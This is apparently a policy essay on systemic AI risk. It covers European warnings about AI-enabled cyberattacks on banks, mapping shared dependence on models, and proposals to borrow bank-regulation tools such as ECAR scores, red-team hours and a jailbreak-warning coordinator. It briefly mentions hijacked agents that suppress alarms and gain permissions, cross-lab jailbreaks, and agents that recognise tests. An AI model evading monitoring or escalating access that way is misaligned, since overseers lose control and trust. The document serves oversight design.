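In the summer of 2026 the authorities turned their attention to AI itself, mainly to its use by attackers. *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) explains that advanced models can turn a newly discovered software weakness into a working attack within minutes or hours, compared with the days or weeks human experts used to need. Software companies often get 90 days to fix a weakness before its discoverer makes it public. If models find hundreds of weaknesses at once, a bank has to choose between leaving some open and installing fixes without proper testing. The second choice could cause another outage like CrowdStrike's, because a faulty fix that every bank installs overnight exposes them all to the same failure.

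The ESRB also warned about concentration. A few companies develop the most advanced models, and they depend on cloud companies and on free software that almost everyone uses. It added that a financial institution can struggle to establish where it uses AI, because it is in customer services, internal agents and products from outside suppliers. According to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), its board had rated systemic cyber risk "severe" in June.

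The ESRB's warning, published on 7 July, gave banks no deadline, but a letter the ECB sent the same day did. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Claudia Buch (2026), the head of ECB banking supervision, asked bank chief executives for a plan by 31 October. Each bank had to explain how it would fix weaknesses faster, improve its detection of attacks, and check that its suppliers could keep up. The letter went to 110 banks, according to OODA Loop.

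The ECB will compare all the plans and tell banks what it finds. This could reveal common exposures that no bank can see alone, for example if sixty plans rely on the same security company in an emergency. But the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on banks' technology risks from September 2026 to February 2027 to give them time for the more urgent work. This delays some of the information that supervisors would need for the comparison.

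Banks want advanced models for defence too. Cyprus Mail (2026) reported in July that eurozone banks had no access to some models that developers had restricted because of the models' hacking abilities. The ESRB called for measures to give the EU access. Access would help banks find their own weaknesses before attackers do, but if they all relied on one model, they would probably all miss the same weaknesses.

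Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank of England and the FSB, raised the warning with the G20 in August. His letter, which the FSB (2026) summarises, calls on governments to support the safe release of advanced models and on financial firms to make sure they and their critical suppliers can recover from an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes the letter's concern about "highly concentrated third-party service providers". In October the FSB recommended twelve voluntary practices for adopting AI, one of which covers dependence on outside suppliers.

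Defenders as well as attackers can cause a joint failure. The trade association UK Finance points out that if a supplier shut down a service as a precaution, many firms could lose it at once. That would repeat the pattern that followed the failure of the bank Herstatt in 1974.

### What a map of dependence would need

The outages revealed links between organisations only by breaking them. A supervisor who wanted to know about such links beforehand would need a map with several layers, as three hospitals with different software suppliers illustrate:

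| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | First | Second | Third |
| AI model | X | X | Y |
| Cloud region | London | Frankfurt | London |

A fault in model X would affect hospitals A and B, and a power failure in London would affect A and C, though the hospitals' contracts show no shared dependence. If a developer had made Y by fine-tuning X, the fault might affect all three. The map would also need to record what each hospital uses the model for, how long the hospital can manage without it, and whether it has tested a replacement. The replacement needs its own entry, because its supplier may have promised the same spare capacity to everyone. The law-firm blog Regulation Tomorrow suggests that firms ask whether their backup would cope if others relying on the same provider were disrupted too. A single firm can rarely answer that, because it doesn't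 know who the others are.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how knowledge about a model is split among those who develop, adapt and use it. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it. The companies that adapt it may know little about either, and the final user understands the use but may never hear about the weaknesses. Microsoft, a cloud supplier, helped to fund the research, and the paper's conclusion that responsibility should not rest on one party would suit several large companies. The description is still hard to dispute, and it applies to data as much as to responsibility.

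Finance is the sector closest to having mapped its dependence on AI. Under DORA, every financial firm has to keep a register of its technology contracts. For critical functions, it has to state how easily it could replace the supplier and name important subcontractors. From March 2027, British firms will have to report similar information. These registers describe contracts but do not record which model, or which version of it, each service uses.

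Private companies hold the rest of the data. AI providers know their direct customers, cloud companies know which services run in which region, and Hugging Face knows how often people download a model but not what they do with it. The AI Office can demand information from model providers, and financial supervisors can demand it from banks and designated suppliers, but neither can see which hospitals use a particular model through a small software company. To complete even the three columns above, the AI Office would need records from the software companies and the hospitals.

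## Proposals to use bank-style measures in AI regulation

Researchers have proposed adapting several parts of bank regulation to AI, including scores for each model, safeguards that tighten when progress is fast, and a list of systemically important companies. These proposals are most useful for the information a regulator would collect about weaknesses that competing companies share. The scores are less convincing, because nobody has shown that they predict harm. The EU's AI Office could already obtain some of this information, but it would have to do most of the calculations itself, since no provider knows enough about its competitors or their customers.

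### Scoring a model used inside a laboratory

The most detailed plan comes from Mehta and applies to systems that AI companies use internally. Few rules cover these systems, although companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. Each system would receive three scores:

- Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) is training compute × autonomy × reach. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry.
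- Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the system misbehave. An hour counts for more if the tester is independent and has fuller access to the model.
- The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the system behaves safely when testers attack it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks.

Mehta works through the example of "Model X", an invented research agent with about 400 users, all of them company staff. Its developer trained it with 3 × 10^26 operations. It has broad access to tools, so its autonomy is 0.70. It can also add code to a pipeline that feeds the company's products, which raises its reach to 0.15:

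ECAR = 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

The regulator is unsure of these values, partly because the company has not fully disclosed which tools the agent can use. Autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. To discourage secrecy, the regulator uses the highest plausible values and gets a score of 6.4 × 10^25. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25, so Model X falls into it. In this example, the uncertainty about reach matters more than the secrecy about tools. Even if the company proved that autonomy was exactly 0.70, the score would be 5.25 × 10^25, which is still in the strictest tier.

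The testing score works like this:

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| An outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |

The total of 588 hours is below the 1,000 that the strictest tier requires. Model X also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the minimum of 0.75. The company therefore has to restrict the agent's network connections, stop it from writing to the pipeline until an independent audit, give it no new users or tools, and let outsiders evaluate it.

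Mehta describes all the thresholds as illustrative and the access weights as placeholders, but they would affect what companies do. The company could make up the missing 412 hours with about 1,370 more hours of testing by its own staff, or with 412 hours of testing by the national institute if it gave the institute full access. The weights therefore reward a company for giving outsiders access, but a company with a large testing team could rely on its own staff instead. Mehta suggests giving less credit for tests that repeat earlier ones, which would make this harder.

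Nagaraj and Lee identify a problem that also affects ECAR. An attacker who hijacks an agent can simultaneously make harmful actions more likely, suppress alarms and gain new permissions. In one of their examples, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the separate averages. An ECAR score based on the agent's permissions on a normal day would therefore be too low, unless the upper estimate of reach included the permissions an attacker could gain.

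### Safeguards that tighten when progress is fast

Bank regulators can now apply Crockett's idea of building up defences in good years, by requiring banks to hold extra capital in a lending boom and lifting that requirement in a downturn. Their usual guide is how far lending has grown ahead of the economy. They do not have to follow this measure, but they must explain their decision publicly.

Mehta proposes an equivalent guide for AI, the Capability Surge Index. Its main component is the recent growth in the combined ECAR of the most important laboratories. It also includes how quickly scores on standard agent tasks are rising, and whether models have crossed danger thresholds set in advance. Companies would need stricter safeguards when the index rises, and the rules would relax when progress slows. Mehta thinks rules that can relax are more likely to survive a change of government.

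The main component scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, so every score would stay the same if all systems became twice as autonomous. The combined ECAR would not rise unless the companies also used more compute. G-SIB scores have the same weakness. The other components might still show the increase.

The case for relaxing the rules is also weaker than in banking. A recession causes losses that capital can absorb, whereas a pause in AI progress does not make existing models safer. Companies may spend the pause building those models into more products, so common exposure could grow while the index falls.

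Companies might also rush to finish a model before the rules tighten, or hide their progress. To discourage this, Mehta would base the rules on growth over the previous weeks or months and tighten them gradually, with an immediate response only if a model crossed a danger threshold.

### A list of important AI companies

Mehta's list of "Systemically Important AI Institutions" would cover laboratories whose failure or compromise would seriously affect the rest of the industry, because of their models' capabilities, their computing power or how many products depend on them. The AI Act classifies models, so each new model needs its own assessment. A company would stay on Mehta's list when it replaced a model, which would give supervisors a longer record to study.

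Other proposals use similar labels for different purposes. The think tank New Consensus writes of "Systemically Important Technology Institutions" because it is concerned about AI companies going bankrupt, and it would turn failed AI providers into public research utilities. Senator Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a US Senate bill, would tax "systemically important AI activity". An EU list would need to specify which kind of failure it addresses, because a bankrupt company with a harmless model could leave thousands of customers without a service, while a small, profitable company could have a model that helps people make weapons.

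Large banks also have to write "living wills", which are plans for closing the bank in an orderly way. Mehta wants laboratories to write similar plans for shutting down a dangerous model, partly because writing them would uncover hidden dependencies before a crisis. This is one of the better ideas to borrow. If a thousand hospitals use the model, for example, its provider would have to find out how long each one needs to switch. But voluntary plans may not last. Mehta notes that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy included commitments to pause, and that the company replaced those commitments in 2026 with roadmaps and risk reports.

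### When the same weakness appears at several laboratories

Under Mehta's plan, companies and outside testers would report weaknesses to a government coordinator, which in the EU would be the AI Office. The coordinator would pass the reports to specialist groups, such as one for cyberattacks and another for biological and chemical weapons. It would also track what laboratories have in common, such as training data, cloud providers, software tools and staff who move between them.

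Warnings would cover patterns that no laboratory could spot alone. One would go out if the same type of jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, worked on models from two or more laboratories within a set period, and another if several laboratories crossed a danger threshold in the same period.

A threshold of two laboratories is low, however. Suppose there are six laboratories, and each new type of jailbreak has an independent 30% chance of working at each one. It would work at two or more of them 58% of the time, even if they shared no weaknesses. To find out whether laboratories do share weaknesses, the coordinator would have to compare how often the same type of jailbreak works at more than one laboratory with how often this would happen by chance, as Gorbett and colleagues did with models' errors. It would therefore need reports of unsuccessful attacks as well as successful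 ones.

Weaknesses shared across models can be less dangerous than independent ones. Suppose five laboratories each have a 10% chance that a new jailbreak works on their model. A criminal who needs only one model has a 41% chance of finding one if the failures are independent, but only a 10% chance if all five models always fail together. Shared failures are worse for a hospital that keeps a second model as a backup, because the backup fails whenever the main model does. A supervisor who treated every correlation as a danger would therefore misjudge the risk of misuse.

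The warnings could still help prevent misuse. A jailbreak that works on two laboratories' models may well work on a third's, and the third laboratory, if warned, could fix the problem before anyone exploited it. The coordinator would need to pass on reports quickly, but it would not need a correlation figure.

Mehta acknowledges that the necessary measurements do not exist yet and that banking needed decades to build its reporting systems. A government could also misuse the coordinator's information to pressure companies. Mehta's remedies include legal limits on how officials may use the reports, and a law that expires unless legislators renew it. The coordinator would also need strong security, because a collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to thieves.

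### Why AI has no counterpart to bank capital

Nagaraj and Lee compare AI agents with the models that banks use for decisions such as whom to lend to. Supervisors expect a bank to check these models before and during use. The table gives some of their conclusions about which practices carry over:

| Practice in banking | Counterpart for AI agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| A register of models | A register of agents, ranked by autonomy, reach and whether people can undo their actions | Yes |
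| Separate teams to build, check and audit | The same division | Yes |
| Independent experts who challenge the model | Independent red-teaming | Partly, because attackers adapt |
| Continuous monitoring | Records of agents' behaviour and of changes to the underlying model | Partly, because conditions change and agents may recognise tests |
| Expected loss = chance of default × share lost × amount owed | Expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × reach | In structure, but the three factors rise together |
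| Diversification | Running many agents | No, if they share a model |
| Capital | Limits on what agents can do | No |

The comparison relies on American guidance from 2011. According to Rodríguez Fernández (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, regulators replaced it in April 2026 with a version that excludes generative AI and AI agents. The practices that carry over best are therefore ones that the new guidance does not apply to these systems.

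The argument about capital has three parts. First, a bank can add up its losses because they are all measured in money. If an agent leaks a password, pays the wrong person and breaks a reporting rule, the harms have no common unit, and converting them into one would hide a value judgement. Second, a euro of capital covers a euro of loss from any source, while a safeguard works only against particular harms. For example, staff who approve payments cannot restore a deleted database. Third, a bank can cover a loss with later earnings, but nobody can make leaked medical records secret again.

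Nagaraj and Lee therefore replace the single capital figure with a set of acceptable combinations of safeguards. For example, a company might be allowed to run a payment agent if staff approve every transfer, or if all transfers are small and the company can reverse them for a day. Neither combination would make an agent that can publish patients' records acceptable, so the company would have to remove that power.

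The argument that money cannot absorb the harm is convincing. But capital also gives a bank's owners a reason to be careful, because they lose their money first. Requiring AI providers to hold equity or insurance against claims could create the same incentive, even though the payments would not undo the damage. Mehta's plan is also compatible with the argument, since its "buffers" are isolation, limits and audits.

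### Assessing models and platforms together

Hacker and colleagues would remove the restriction to the most advanced models from the definition of systemic risk and, eventually, the condition about the EU market. If a model omitted a drug allergy at a thousand hospitals, that error could then count as a systemic risk even if older models made the same mistake.

Hacker and colleagues also want regulators to assess a model together with the platform it runs on. The preamble to the AI Act suggests that a large platform that manages its risks under the Digital Services Act (DSA) has usually met its AI Act duties for an embedded model. They argue that this makes sense only if the platform examines how the model changes the platform's risks, how the platform changes the model's risks, and what new risks the combination creates.

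Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of health questions wrong. A test of the model would show only that percentage. If a search engine puts the chatbot's answer at the top of ten million health searches a day, people will see 100,000 wrong answers daily, and many may not read further. The assessor needs the platform's figures to work out how far the errors spread.

A joint assessment would be useful for products such as Grok on X, but it covers a model together with a platform, not with a competitor's model. Hacker and colleagues recognise that several models can fail at once, yet they propose no comparable procedure for measuring that risk.

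### Objections and replies

Mehta raises many of the strongest objections to the comparison with banks. Investors do not constantly update the price of an AI laboratory's risk, and laboratories have no balance sheet of capabilities. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so an auditor can notice when something is missing. An auditor has no such equation for noticing that a laboratory has left out a dangerous capability.

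Companies that score their own systems could choose convenient values for autonomy and reach. Banks did something similar with their own risk models, and the Basel Committee responded with a floor. If a bank's model puts its risk-weighted assets at €50 billion and the standard formula puts them at €100 billion, the bank must use at least €72.5 billion. Mehta proposes that regulators similarly publish standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach. Companies would disclose both their own score and the standard one, and auditors could penalise false figures. This is a good solution if such tables can be written, but nobody has written one, and trained evaluators might still disagree about whether an agent's autonomy is 0.55 or 0.85.

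AI also has no lender of last resort. A central bank can lend to a bank that is running out of cash, but no authority has an equivalent remedy for a harmful AI system that has already spread. Mehta and Nagaraj and Lee both conclude that prevention matters more for AI than for banks. This objection is weaker for outages, because a government could pay other providers to keep capacity in reserve.

The most serious objection is that scores and tiers could make regulation look more rigorous than it is. Hacker and colleagues report that critics of the AI Act already call its duties "risk theatre". Mehta replies that the scores are a first attempt at measurement, which regulators should correct or reject after pilot exercises. But the planned exercises simulate events such as the theft of a model and measure how quickly people respond. They could show that the reporting system works, but not that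 a model with twice the ECAR would do more damage. To test that, researchers would need incident records from many systems that had already been scored.

Some proposals would copy an institution from finance but focus it on dangerous capabilities. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an American watchdog modelled on Finra, which the brokerage industry funds to regulate itself under government oversight. The new watchdog would develop tests for areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats. Hacker and colleagues use a wider definition but accept that the duties in Article 55 may reasonably apply to only some of the models that can cause systemic risk.

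There are good reasons to keep providers' duties focused in this way. A provider controls what its model can do and which safeguards it has, but it cannot know how many hospitals depend on its rivals' models. If the law required an estimate, the provider would have to guess. Testing capabilities is also hard enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

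If providers do not measure shared dependence, somebody else has to. The simplest arrangement is for providers to report the facts they hold, such as their customers, spare capacity and incidents, and for a supervisor to combine them.

### Who could compute each measure

The AI Office has had the powers for part of this since August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists them: it can demand information under Article 91, evaluate models under Article 92, order corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101. The table shows how they could support four bank-style measures:

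| Measure | Who holds the data | Provision that could support it | Decision it could change | Could one provider compute it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnectedness | Providers, software and cloud companies, customers | Article 55(1)(b); the Code's model-independent information; Article 91 | Whether to designate a model; how fast to withdraw one | Only for its direct customers |
| Joint failure | Anyone who can test the models; for unreleased models, their developers | The Code's model evaluations; Article 92 | Which model can serve as a backup; which laboratories to warn | Partly, using rivals' public models |
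| Spread between agents | Each company, for its own agents | The Code's model evaluations and risk modelling; Article 92 | What agents may do and whom they may contact | Only within its own systems |
| System-wide stress test | Providers, customers and the customers' supervisors | No duty to hold one; Articles 91 and 92 could supply some of the data | How much reserve capacity to arrange; whom to move first | No |

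A map of interconnectedness would matter most if the Commission wanted to take a model off the market. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If a recall left a thousand hospitals without their model overnight, it might do more harm than the fault that prompted it. With a map, the Commission could let the hospitals without a replacement keep the model for longer, or restrict only its most dangerous functions.

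Totals from each provider would not be enough for this. If three providers each report 400 hospitals as customers, there could be 400 hospitals that each use all three models, or 1,200 that each use one and have no backup. The AI Office would need the hospitals' names to tell the difference.

The Office would also need a legal reason to ask, because requests under Article 91 have to help it check whether a provider is complying with the Act. It could argue that a provider cannot assess risks "at Union level" under Article 55(1)(b) without knowing who depends on its model. That argument is strong for risks specific to advanced capabilities, but much weaker for ordinary errors that older models also make.

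Rodríguez Fernández points out that bank regulators do not directly supervise companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and proposes designating critical AI providers the way DORA does for technology companies. This may be an easier route for financial supervisors, because they could ask about banks' dependence on a model without first showing that its capabilities were unusually advanced.

The AI Office can get better access for testing joint failure than any provider, since a provider can test its rivals' models only through their public products. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) allows the Office to request access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on. This access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. The Office can also make the provider switch off logs of the tests, so that the provider cannot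 train its next model on the questions. The Office could therefore give several companies' models the same unpublished test, with and without their safeguards.

Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office can appoint outside experts, and the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that laboratories fund shared testing tools so that different evaluators' results are comparable. These tools would be particularly useful for measuring joint failure, which requires giving every model the same questions.

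To measure spread, a provider could plant a harmless instruction in one of its agents and count how many others follow it. This test could understate the spread if it missed links to other companies' agents. The provider might find that each affected agent passed the instruction to 0.8 others on average and conclude that an outbreak would die out, when those links pushed the true figure above 1. The AI Office could ask several providers to run a joint test in a sealed environment, though the Code does not oblige them to agree.

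Real incidents could supply some of the same figures. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission could also ask how many agents were running, how many received a harmful message and how many acted on it. With those three numbers for each incident, it could begin to compare how easily harmful behaviour spread. It would need to check the answers, because the most demanding duties rest on what providers say about themselves, as an open letter summarised by Uuk points out.

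No provider can run a system-wide stress test alone, because the result depends on what everyone else does. The ESRB makes a similar point about defence against cyberattacks in *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). It describes efforts by single entities as "insufficient" and calls for a coordinated response from AI providers, software companies, financial institutions and authorities.

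Finance is the best sector to start with, because banks already keep registers of their technology suppliers and the EU's financial authorities have a framework for coordinating after a major cyber incident. An exercise like the one suggested for hospitals could begin with the Commission withdrawing a model that several large banks use. The AI Office would then ask other providers how many new customers they could take that week.
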